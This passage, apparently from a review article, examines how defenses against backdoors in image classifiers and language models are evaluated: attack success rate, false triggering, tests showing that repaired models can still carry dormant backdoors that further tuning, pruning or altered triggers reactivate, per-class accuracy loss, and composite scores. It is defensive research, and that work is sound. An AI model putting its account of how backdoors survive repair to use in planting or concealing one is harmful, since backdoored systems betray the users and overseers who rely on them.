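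The comparison between 95% and 46% therefore favors the repair more than it seems to, because the 46% comes from the layer that produced the most good answers. A tenfold difference implies that only about 3% of answers were good at layer 20, roughly a twentieth of the expected share. Choosing the layer by string match would have left a model that was still almost useless whenever the trigger appeared.

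The BASR counts every answer short of "good" as a success for the attacker, so a repair that removed the backdoor completely but left the model unable to answer anything would have a BASR of 100%. The BASR is closer to the robust accuracy used for classifiers than to an ASR, and it has the same form as the performance drop rate that Liu and colleagues use for clean accuracy. The share of refusals, which the post reports separately, is a better guide to whether the backdoor still works. The BASR also misses cases in which the backdoor replaces an answer that would have been wrong anyway, as the author acknowledges.

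The re-test covers one kind of backdoor in two older 7B models and has not been peer reviewed, although the author released the code and data. Evaluators are especially tempted to use string matching when the backdoor produces a fixed refusal, so the gap may be smaller for backdoors that they score by behavior from the start. Still, readers can accept the main finding without much trust in the judge, because "We are sorry" and "I am sorry" are clearly both refusals.

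### Activations by the wrong text

An ASR measured with the exact trigger does not show whether similar text also activates the backdoor. The false-trigger rate (FTR) is the share of prompts that produce the attacker's target when they contain text that only resembles the trigger. Liu and colleagues report it for two classification datasets, one for detecting harmful Twitter posts and one for identifying emotions. These are some of their results for Llama-2 7B.

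| Attack and dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Twitter | 92.0% | 99.0% | 10.5% |
| CBA, Twitter | 92.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| VPI, Emotion | 68.3% | 100% | 27.3% |
| UBA, Emotion | 65.3% | 99.0% | 84.0% |

ASR does not distinguish the first two attacks, but the CBA model responds to almost anything that resembles its trigger. CBA spreads several trigger words over the prompt, and its FTR of 99% suggests that the model never learned to require all of them. The 10.5% FTR for BadNets may not reflect any false triggering, since the model also misclassified 8% of ordinary posts. An FTR therefore needs a clean-model baseline too. It also depends on how closely the false triggers resemble the real one, which the definition leaves to the evaluator.

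A backdoor with a high FTR is easier to set off by accident and easier for a defender to find, because an approximate guess at the trigger is enough. BackdoorLLM may contain an example of accidental triggering. It gives one trigger as "Current year: 2024", but two of the successful attacks it prints have "Current year 2023" in the prompt. Unless these are misprints, the model was responding to the wrong year. In the forum post, the backdoored model also reacted to text related in meaning to its trigger.

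Other papers use similar names for a much easier test. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a "false positive rate" of at most 1.2% on 5,000 general-purpose queries, and 0.3% or less for triggers of two or more words. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses "false trigger rate" for how often the backdoor activates by accident in everyday conversation, and chooses "dormant" as its trigger partly because the word is rare in three large collections of chats. Ordinary prompts seldom contain anything like the trigger, so a backdoor can score near zero on them and still activate on every phrase that closely resembles the trigger.

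Some backdoors require both a trigger and a further condition, so the near misses have to test each part separately. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes such a backdoor, with an ASR of 80.9% when both parts are present. The model was still about 94% accurate on prompts with only the condition and on prompts with only the trigger. Without the trigger-only prompts, a model that had learned to react to the trigger alone would have passed the test.

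## Whether a repaired model still carries the backdoor

A low ASR after a repair shows that the trigger used in the test no longer works on the repaired weights. Many papers also take it to show that the backdoor is gone and the model now behaves like one that never had it. That stronger claim must also hold for variants of the trigger and after any later changes to the weights.

### Why a low ASR is not enough

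A classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. A backdoor raises the target class's score when the trigger is present. Suppose the trigger is a sticker, and a backdoored model scores "speed limit" at 9 and "stop" at 5 for a stop sign with the sticker on it. A repair changes these scores to 5.9 and 6. The image no longer counts toward the ASR, and a repair that did the same for every test image would have an ASR of zero. But if the repaired model scores "speed limit" at only 1 for the same sign without the sticker, the trigger still adds almost 5 points, and a slight change to the weights or the sticker could bring the attack back.

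Some attackers create such a state on purpose. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that stays dormant until someone prunes the model (deletes some of its weights to make it smaller). On CIFAR-10, the full model had an ASR of 0.40%. Pruning half of it raised the ASR to 99.99%, with the same trigger and no further training. Nobody had repaired this model, so the result is not evidence about repairs, but it shows that a model with a near-zero ASR can still carry an intact backdoor.

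In 2024, two teams proposed tests for whether a repaired model still carries the backdoor. One test measures how easily the attack success rate (ASR) rises again, and the other compares the model's internal activations with those it had before the repair.

### ASR after further tuning

The first measure comes from Min, Qin and colleagues (not the team behind CROW) in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They train the repaired model a little further on a small set of images, a few of which have the trigger and the attacker's label, and then measure the ASR again. A model that has lost the backdoor should have to learn it from scratch, which is hard with so few examples. If the ASR jumps, the repaired model probably still had most of the backdoor.

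On CIFAR-10, the further tuning consisted of five passes over 1,000 images, 1 to 10 of which had the trigger, depending on the attack. The team tested five published repairs. One prunes neurons (ANP), three fine-tune the model on clean images (I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST), and one reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it (BTI-DBF). For reference, they also tested a clean model and a backdoored model that they had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. They call this repair exact purification, and a real defender could not do it. The table gives averages over four attacks on a ResNet-18 with 5% of the training data poisoned.

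| Model | ASR before further tuning | ASR after further tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before the tuning, these models have nearly the same ASR, and FST scores as well as the clean model. Afterwards the gap is more than 80 points.

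The ASR did not recover in every case. On ResNet-50, a larger network, the patch attack's ASR after an I-BAU repair rose only from 1.2% to 17.9%, whereas it reached 100% on ResNet-18. With 1% of the data poisoned, the Blended attack's ASR after an ANP repair rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, which is below the clean model's 2.8%, so by this measure ANP had removed that backdoor.

Min and colleagues explain the recovery by how far each repair moves the weights. They mix the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired model, W₁:

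W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the published repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. The published repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, at a point where a little tuning can bring the backdoor back. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025) reports something similar for plain fine-tuning, which often gets stuck where the model fits both the clean and the poisoned images well.

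### Any model can learn a backdoor

A high ASR after tuning on triggered images does not prove that the repaired model still carried the backdoor, because attackers create backdoors by training on such images. With enough triggered images and enough training, a model that never had a backdoor would also reach 100%.

This is correct, which is why the clean model in the table matters. If the evaluator gives a clean model exactly the same tuning, that model's ASR shows how much of the backdoor a model can learn from scratch on that budget. Only the repaired model's excess over that figure suggests that part of the backdoor survived the repair. For ANP, the excess is 83.9 − 2.7, or about 81 points.

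The excess depends on the budget. It is close to zero with no tuning, when both models have a low ASR, and again with a very large budget, when both approach 100%. The test is informative only at budgets in between, and that range can be narrow. Min and colleagues used 5 triggered images for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and note that 10 would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly. Choosing a budget at which the clean model's ASR stays low is reasonable, but a result such as "94% after further tuning" depends on the budget as well as the model. Reporting the ASR of both models at several budgets would be more informative.

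Results for different attacks are hard to compare when the tuning sets contain different numbers of triggered images. After an ANP repair, tuning with five triggered images brought the ASR back to 100% for the patch attack, while tuning with one brought it back to only 55% for Blended. These figures do not show that ANP removed Blended more thoroughly.

A clean model is also an imperfect control because it has not been repaired. Pruning or fine-tuning might make any network learn new associations faster, whether or not it ever had a backdoor. The model repaired by exact purification is partial evidence against this, since it was also backdoored and then fine-tuned, yet it resisted as well as the clean one. But its repair had specifically trained it to ignore the trigger. An evaluator could settle the matter by applying each repair to a clean model and then tuning that model on the same budget.

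### The backdoor existence coefficient

The second measure, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), requires no tuning. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) defines it by comparing three models: the backdoored model B, the repaired model R and a clean model C. The evaluator first finds the neurons in each layer of B that respond most to the trigger, then runs triggered images through all three models and records the activations of neurons in those positions.

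A standard similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the recordings. It is high if images that look alike to one model also look alike to the other, and it equals 1 when a model is compared with itself. If S(R,B) is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored model in one layer, and S(C,B) the similarity between the clean and the backdoored model, the layer's value is

(S(R,B) − S(C,B)) / (1 − S(C,B))

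and the BEC is the average over all layers. The backdoored model itself has a BEC of 1 and the clean model a BEC of 0. Suppose that in some layer the clean model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.4 and the repaired model's is 0.85. The layer's value is then 0.45 / 0.6, or 0.75, so on this scale the repaired model is three quarters of the way from clean to backdoored.

The BEC remained high for repaired models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was highest for FST and relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, which also repairs the model by fine-tuning.

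A high BEC, which Zhu and colleagues read as a sign of a dormant backdoor, could also arise because a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so its neurons keep their positions and much of their function. In a clean model trained separately, the neuron in a given position may do something unrelated. Some of the similarity between R and B may therefore come from the inherited weights, and the BEC of an exactly purified model would show how much. BEC is also sensitive to measurement error when S(C,B) is close to 1. If S(C,B) is 0.90, a repaired model with an S(R,B) of 0.95 has a BEC of 0.5, and an error of 0.02 in S(R,B) shifts the BEC by 0.2.

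### Changing the trigger instead of the model

To check whether a high BEC matters in practice, Zhu and colleagues also measured the ASR with a slightly altered trigger. They searched for the alteration that did most to restore the attack, within a fixed limit on how far any pixel could change. On CIFAR-10, with full access to the weights, this raised the average ASR over six repairs and seven attacks from 17% to 94%. (The 17% is high for repaired models because one method, NC, left four of the seven backdoors untouched.)

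Those figures are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than the similarly bad ones for further tuning, because the same search also worked on the clean models used as a control. Small optimized changes to an image can fool almost any network, including one without a backdoor.

| Network and dataset | Full access, clean model | Full access, repaired models | Queries only, clean model | Queries only, repaired models |
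|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the excess over the clean model is 9 points with full access and 3 points when the evaluator can only query the model. I-BAU's average with full access, 84.8%, is no higher than the clean model's. The evidence of a surviving backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the excess is 31 points with full access and 27 with queries only. The result depends on the limit on the alteration, just as it depends on the number of triggered images in the tuning test. The ASR stays low under a tight limit and approaches 100% for every repair under a loose one.

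The BEC correlated strongly with this ASR for most attacks, but it is unreliable for comparing some repairs. FT-SAM had a much lower BEC than FST, yet their average ASRs with full access were almost the same, at 96.0% and 96.5%.

Min and colleagues ran a similar test with a separate small alteration for each triggered image, which raised the average ASR of the repaired models by 66 points. An earlier version of their search had found alterations that also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for alterations that worked on an exactly purified model. The final alterations had little effect on clean models. The penalty makes the test more specific to the backdoor, but it also partly explains the low ASR on clean models, which is therefore not a fully independent check.

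### What later work has accepted and disputed

People who study repairs now widely accept that a low ASR does not establish robust removal. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites both 2024 papers as showing this. Researchers have also begun to test new repairs by tuning the repaired model further. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted the same tuning.

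It is less clear whether any existing repair passes. Min and colleagues proposed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which pushes the weights further away from the backdoored model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described above, its average ASR was 2.2% before further tuning and 4.6% after, close to the clean model's 2.7%. But the result depends on a step size. Against Blended, the smallest step they tried left an ASR of 6%, which rose to 33% after tuning. The largest left an ASR of 1%, which did not rise, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, they used one step size for two of the attacks and a larger one for the other two. A defender who does not know the attack could not do this. They suggest choosing the step size by how much it reduces clean accuracy.

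Zhu, Wei and colleagues dispute how far PAM generalizes. PAM relies on BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger, and they argue that this reconstruction is too weak for attacks whose effect is entangled with the model's ordinary features. They define complete unlearning as removing the backdoor effect entirely while matching a clean model's performance on clean inputs. They report that their own method keeps the ASR low even after attempts to restore the backdoor. The results for their method so far come from their own team, as PAM's did in 2024.

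All of these measures require things that a defender rarely has.

| Measure | What the evaluator needs | What the value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ASR after further tuning | Triggered images, the repaired model's weights, a clean model | Number of triggered images, amount of tuning |
| BEC | Triggered images, the backdoored model, a clean model | Which neurons are compared, which clean model |
| ASR with an altered trigger | Triggered images, access to the weights or many queries, a clean model | Size of the alteration, number of queries |

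The first item in every row is the original trigger. A defender without it could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, run the repair and check that the second backdoor is gone, but this check can miss an original backdoor that survives. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which covers backdoors in text retrievers, the components that find documents for a search system, includes a defense that plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearns it. The defense removed the planted association but not the attacker's. It was designed for image classifiers, so a better adaptation might do more.

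TrojAI's final report, from January 2026, lists complete backdoor removal as an unsolved problem. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody knows how to remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance, even after a detector has found it. The program's repair score, Fidelity, is calculated from attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy, so a high value shows that the known trigger has mostly stopped working, but not that the backdoor is gone.

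## Loss of accuracy on clean inputs

A repair can stop the trigger from working but also make the model worse at its ordinary task. Researchers usually measure this loss as the change in clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on clean inputs after the repair minus the accuracy before it. If a sign classifier is right on 92% of ordinary photographs before a repair and 89.5% after it, the change is −2.5 percentage points.

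There is no agreed limit on how large a loss is acceptable. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), which introduced the FST repair, treats an accuracy of around 92% as satisfactory and a drop of up to 2.5% as not significant. But a fall from 92% to 89.5% raises the error rate from 8% to 10.5%, so the model makes nearly a third more mistakes.

Most papers list the accuracy of the backdoored and the repaired model for each attack. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine published repairs. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU lowered average accuracy over ten attacks from 93.0% to 88.7%. SAU left accuracy between 89% and 92% for eight of the attacks, but for LF, which uses a low-frequency trigger, it lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 72.7% and left an attack success rate of 2.5%.

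### Three reference points

An evaluator can compare the clean accuracy (A) of the repaired model (R) with that of the backdoored model before repair (B) or of a clean model trained the same way (C). The evaluator can also apply the same repair to the clean model, which produces a fourth model (C′).

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired model with backdoored model | A(R) − A(B) | What the repair did to the model the user already had |
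| Repaired model with clean model | A(R) − A(C) | How far the user still is from an honestly trained model |
| Clean model after and before repair | A(C′) − A(C) | What the repair costs when there is no backdoor |

The first comparison is the most common and requires only the suspect model and some labeled clean images. It gives the same result as the second if the backdoor has no effect on ordinary inputs. *PBP* (2024), which proposes a repair for malware classifiers, describes an ideal backdoored model as one that responds to clean inputs exactly as a clean model does.

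Backdoored models can be much less accurate than clean ones. When Abad and colleagues trained VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.4% without poison and averaged 51.7% with the WaNet attack, which slightly warps the image. A repair that left accuracy at 51.7% would show no loss compared with the backdoored model but a loss of about 21 points compared with the clean one. A repair that raised accuracy to 60% would show a gain of about 8 points over the backdoored model, even though the repaired model would still be about 12 points below the clean one. The choice of reference point hardly matters for Narcissus, a clean-label attack that left the same network at 72.1%.

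The second comparison has the opposite fault, because it attributes accuracy lost in the attack to the repair. Only the third measures the loss caused by the repair alone.

### Repairing a model that has no backdoor

Abad and colleagues want every defense paper to report the accuracy of clean models after a repair. This matters because users rarely know which models have a backdoor and will repair many clean ones too. If a company repairs 100 purchased models, 5 of which have a backdoor, and the repair lowers each model's accuracy by 4 points, the 95 clean models lose accuracy with no benefit.

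Abad and colleagues included a poisoning rate of zero in their own tests. The table compares it with a rate of 5% for four defenses. I-BAU and NAD repair a trained model. NAD does this by training the model to imitate the internal activations of a fine-tuned copy. ABL and Metasift start from the suspect training data. With no poison and no defense, the four networks in the study averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K.

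| Defense | CIFAR-100, no poison | CIFAR-100, 5% poison | ImageNet-1K, no poison | ImageNet-1K, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 0.1% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 70.9% | 71.1% |

I-BAU halved accuracy on CIFAR-100 whether or not there was a backdoor, so the damage came mostly from the repair. After NAD, accuracy on ImageNet-1K was no better than random guessing among a thousand classes. ABL did not harm clean models but greatly reduced the accuracy of models trained on poisoned data, so testing without a backdoor cannot replace testing with one. Metasift ruined the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 models but left the ImageNet-1K models intact, so results on one dataset don't reliably predict results on another.

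These averages are rough. Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of them can perform. The averages also exclude runs that failed. With BadExpert, a defense that screens inputs, average accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K was 78.7%, about 9 points higher than with no defense. BadExpert is unlikely to have improved the models that much, so its average probably covers fewer networks.

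How much I-BAU lowers clean accuracy depends heavily on its settings. Song and colleagues found that it lowered the clean accuracy of backdoored CIFAR-100 models by only 0.7 to 4.6 points when they picked the best number of repair rounds for each model. They chose that number using the ASR, which a defender without the trigger could not measure.

### How an average hides a damaged class

Even with the right reference point, clean accuracy is an average over all test images, and a repair can ruin one class while barely changing it. Song and colleagues show why by splitting the change into classes. Let R_c be the change in accuracy on class c, n_c the number of test images in that class, and N the total number of test images. Then

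change in overall accuracy = Σ (n_c / N) · R_c

where the sum runs over all classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of equal size, so each has a weight of 1/100. If accuracy on one class falls from 80% to 28% and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 52 / 100, or 0.52 points. With C equal classes, a loss of δ points in one class lowers the average by δ / C, so the more classes there are, the smaller the visible effect.

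Rare classes have even less weight. The GTSRB traffic-sign test set has 12,630 images. If 60 of them showed a particular sign, a repaired model could go from always recognizing that sign to never recognizing it, and overall accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point.

Gains in other classes can completely hide one class's loss in the overall accuracy. If a repair lowers accuracy by 52 points in one class and raises it by 52 in another of the same size, the overall change is zero.

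One possible remedy is macro accuracy, the plain average of the class accuracies, which gives a rare sign the same weight as a common one. However, gains in some classes can still cancel losses in others. When Song and colleagues recalculated their GTSRB results this way, the change in accuracy shifted by only 0.46 points on average. Macro accuracy held steady or rose in 14 of 16 cases, but some classes got worse in all 14.

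### Worst-class and tail loss

Song and colleagues count only losses in accuracy, so that gains in some classes don't cancel losses in others. The preservation loss of class c, D_c, is the class's accuracy before the repair minus its accuracy after, or zero if its accuracy improved. The worst-class preservation loss is the largest D_c.

A single maximum does not show whether the damage stops at one class, so they add a tail preservation loss, which averages the losses of the worst-hit classes. For C classes and a tail level α, it is

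D_tail = min over η of [ η + (1 / ((1 − α)C)) · Σ max(D_c − η, 0) ]

The formula comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst outcomes. Song and colleagues set α to 0.8, which selects the worst-hit fifth of the classes.

Suppose a repair changes the accuracies of ten equal classes by −30, −10, −4, −2, 0, +5, +8, +9, +11 and +13 points. These changes add up to zero, so overall accuracy stays the same. The losses are 30, 10, 4, 2 and six zeros, and the worst-class loss is 30 points. For the tail loss, (1 − α)C is 0.2 × 10, or 2. Trying different values of η gives:

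| η | Sum of losses above η | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 + 10 + 4 + 2 = 46 | 0 + 46/2 = 23 |
| 4 | 26 + 6 = 32 | 4 + 32/2 = 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 + 20/2 = 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 + 10/2 = 25 |

The minimum is 20, reached at any η from 4 to 10, and it equals the mean of the two largest losses, 30 and 10. When a fifth of the classes is not a whole number, the formula includes a fraction of one class. For the 43 classes of GTSRB, it adds the eight largest losses and 0.6 of the ninth, then divides the sum by 8.6.

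Two CIFAR-10 results from the study show how the tail loss helps distinguish damage to one class from damage to several. After a patch attack, ANP, the pruning method, had a worst-class loss of 15.5 points and a tail loss of 8.8, while NAD had losses of 18.0 and 16.9. Since the tail covers two classes here, the second-worst class lost only about 2 points under ANP but nearly 16 under NAD.

### Class losses after 48 repairs

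Song and colleagues measured these losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Their three main attacks were WaNet; BadNet, which puts a white square in the corner of the image; and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. The six repairs they tested were ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3. D3, a method by Wei, Liu and Zha, moves the weights away from those of the backdoored model.

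For each dataset and attack, the team trained one backdoored model and repaired it three times with each method, using a different 5% sample of the clean training data each time. Every repair produced several candidate models, for example after different numbers of training passes. The team discarded candidates with an ASR above 10% and kept the one with the highest overall accuracy, so the selected models are those that look best by the usual measures. The team looked at individual classes only after this selection. Fine-tuning and NAD never reduced the ASR of Input-Aware to 10% or less, which left 48 of the 54 combinations.

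Overall accuracy stayed the same or rose in 27 of the 48 results. In 12 of those 27, at least one class still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows five of the results, with changes and losses in percentage points.

| Dataset, attack and repair | ASR | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss | Loss in the attack's target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
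| CIFAR-100, BadNet, ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet, D3 | 2.1% | −7.7 | 18.2 | 29.7 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet, fine-tuning | 9.0% | +2.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 | 5.6 |

In the first row, the worst class accounts for only 0.52 of the 1.9 points lost overall. Against BadNet, ANP lost much less overall accuracy than D3 but far more on its worst class. A user's choice between them would depend on whether a moderate loss across many classes is worse than losing most of the accuracy on one.

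On Input-Aware, D3 raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points even though the 20 worst-hit classes lost 11.1 points on average. Those losses alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 points, so the other 80 classes must have gained about 3.7 points on average to offset them. Some of that gain may reflect a poor starting point, since the backdoored model classified only 63.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 69.7% for the WaNet model on the same dataset.

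In 36 of the 48 combinations, the attacker's target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition. For WaNet on GTSRB, the target class lost nothing under any of the six repairs, while some other class lost between 5 and 16 points. However, a repair that weakens whatever pushes triggered images toward the target could also make the model less likely to recognize genuine images of that class. This may have happened with ANP on CIFAR-100, where the target was the worst-hit class in all three repetitions for both BadNet and WaNet.

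The damaged classes also vary from one repair to another. For each pair of repairs, Song and colleagues took the fifth of classes that each repair damaged most, then divided the number of classes in both sets by the number in at least one. The median was 0.22. Two sets of 20 classes with that overlap would share about 7, compared with about 4 by chance. An evaluator therefore cannot pick a few vulnerable classes in advance and check only those.

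Small worst-class losses may be noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair randomly changed an average of 10% of the images in each class from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the expected change in each class would be zero. But the standard deviation would be about 4.5 points, and the largest loss among 100 classes would typically be around 11 points. The 9-point loss from fine-tuning in the table could therefore easily be chance. The losses of 25 and 52 points are too large for this explanation, and D3's worst-class loss on Input-Aware was between 24 and 26 points in all three repetitions.

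The study's use of the backdoored model as its reference is a harder problem. If that model predicted the target class too often, its accuracy on genuine images of the class may have been inflated, and part of the 52-point drop could be a return to normal accuracy. Class accuracies from a clean model, before and after the same repair, would show whether this happened and how much random change to expect.

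All three repetitions started from the same backdoored model, so the exact figures depend on that model as much as on the repair. The general pattern has more support because it also appeared with two other target classes, two other networks and two clean-label attacks. The size of the loss varied widely, even between similar networks. After BadNet on CIFAR-100, NAD lowered overall accuracy by 9.0 points on a ResNet18 but by only 0.5 points on the closely related PreActResNet18, with tail losses of 22.0 and 6.2 points. A repair does not have to cause a large loss in any class. In one of the clean-label tests, RNP left overall accuracy essentially unchanged, and no class lost more than about 1.5 points.

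A company with enough labeled photographs of each street sign could measure for itself how much accuracy its classifier lost on each sign after the repair, and might find that the classifier no longer recognizes yield signs.

### Language models and MMLU

A model that writes free text has no single clean accuracy. For the language models in TrojAI's repair rounds, Reese and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The evaluator runs the test before and after the repair, and the program's composite score uses the ratio of the two scores.

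The program's leaderboard lists the average MMLU score after repair separately for models with and without a backdoor. The entry with the best composite score averaged 57.9% on backdoored models and 57.6% on clean ones. The second-best entry averaged 53.4% and 51.0%. The entry with the lowest remaining ASR, 40.5%, averaged 25.1% on both kinds of model, which is no better than guessing. Another entry averaged 23.4% on both.

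The ratio makes such damage look milder than it is. If a model scored 59% before the repair and 25% after it, the ratio is 0.42, as though two fifths of its ability remained. Subtracting the 25% that guessing gives from both scores would put the ratio at zero. (A score near 25% can also mean that the model still knows the answers but no longer gives them in the form the test expects.)

MMLU also does not test most of what people use language models for. Evaluators often score it by checking which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write an answer. Raising the temperature does not change which letter is most probable, so the temperature defense in BackdoorLLM would not affect such a score, even though it probably garbled the model's written answers.

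Li, Huang and colleagues suspected that some repairs also weaken a model's safety training. Such damage could leave the MMLU score unchanged, because the questions do not test whether the model refuses harmful requests. The MMLU score is also an average over 57 subjects. If the subjects had equal weight, a loss of 52 points in one would lower the average by only 0.9 points, so the scores for separate subjects are worth reporting for the same reason as class accuracies.

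Tests with written answers, such as MT-Bench, are closer to ordinary use, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions. An evaluator could instead run several hundred ordinary prompts without the trigger and have a judge sort the answers from before and after the repair, as in the re-test of the backdoor-vector repair. Applying the same repair to a clean model and running the same prompts would show how much of any decline comes from the repair alone.

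## Composite scores that combine removal and accuracy

Suppose one repair leaves an ASR of 20% without reducing clean accuracy, while another removes the backdoor completely but lowers clean accuracy by 20 points. Ranking the two requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given fall in ASR, and a composite score's formula fixes that tradeoff. Papers on image classifiers mostly use the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), and the TrojAI program used a score named Fidelity.

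### The two formulas

The DER comes from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the FT-SAM repair:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the ASR before the repair minus the ASR after it, and ΔACC is the same difference for clean accuracy, both written as fractions. Each "max" replaces a negative drop with zero, so a repair that raises accuracy or the ASR scores the same as one that leaves that value unchanged. Adding 1 and halving puts the result between 0 and 1. A DER of 1 means the ASR fell from 100% to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

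A different expression appears in a later paper. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, print

(max(0, ΔACC) − max(0, ΔASR + 1)) / 2

and give its range as 0 to 1. By this expression a perfect repair would score −1. It is almost certainly a misprint, because their results follow the original formula. In one of their tests on Tiny ImageNet, CLP, a method that prunes neurons with unusually large weights, lowered the ASR of a patch backdoor from 99.97% to 0.25% and accuracy from 61.98% to 35.09%. The original formula gives 0.864, which is the value they report.

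Reese and colleagues define Fidelity as a product:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

The first factor is the share of the ASR that the repair removed, and the second is the share of accuracy that the model kept. For language models, the MMLU score replaces accuracy.

### Four repairs of one model

Take a ten-class model with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93%, and suppose that four users treat it differently.

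| What the user does | ASR after | Accuracy after | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 100% | 93% | 0.500 | 0 |
| Wrecks the model | 0% | 10% | 0.585 | 0.108 |
| Removes most of the backdoor at no cost | 20% | 93% | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Removes all of the backdoor at a high cost | 0% | 73% | 0.900 | 0.785 |

Leaving a model unrepaired gives a DER of 0.5, and a repair scores lower only if it reduces accuracy more than it reduces ASR. A DER of 0.585 is therefore barely better than no repair.

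Both scores place the wrecked model, which is no better than guessing, above the untouched one. Its ASR of zero is not evidence of a useful repair, since switching the classifier off would achieve the same. Fidelity at least gives the wrecked model a score close to zero, far below the two useful repairs.

When a defense destroys a model's accuracy, the DER can also depend on which class the model happens to predict afterward. When Iwahana and colleagues applied CLP to a CIFAR-10 model with the WaNet backdoor, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 10.2%, the ASR rose from 99.6% to 100%, and the DER was 0.08. A model that assigns nearly every image to the attacker's target class would produce these figures. If the model had instead assigned nearly every image to any other class, its accuracy would have been about as low, but the ASR would have been near zero and the DER about 0.58.

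### The price of a point of accuracy

In the DER, a point of accuracy is always worth one point of ASR, which is why the last two repairs in the table tie. In Fidelity the rate varies. If a₀ is the ASR before the repair, a the ASR after it and c the accuracy after it, then losing one more point of accuracy lowers Fidelity as much as leaving another

(a₀ − a) / c

points of ASR. For a nearly perfect repair of the model above, the rate is 100/93, or about 1.1 points. For a repair that only lowers the ASR to 80%, it is 20/93, or about 0.2, so accuracy counts for little while most of the backdoor is still there. If the repair removes the backdoor but leaves accuracy at 10%, the rate is 10.

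Neither rate is based on an estimate of harm. Accuracy affects every ordinary input, whereas the ASR matters only when someone presents the trigger. If one street sign in 10,000 has the attacker's sticker on it, giving a point of each equal weight is right only if a successful attack does about as much harm as 10,000 ordinary mistakes. That might be true when a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit, but it is unlikely for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

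The weight a composite score gives to accuracy relative to ASR can decide which method ranks first. On GTSRB, averaged over six attacks, Iwahana and colleagues found that SAU left an ASR of 0.1% and an accuracy of 92.9%, while their own method left 2.4% and 93.9%. SAU has the higher average DER, 0.986 against 0.980. Their method would rank first if a point of accuracy counted for more than about 2.3 points of ASR.

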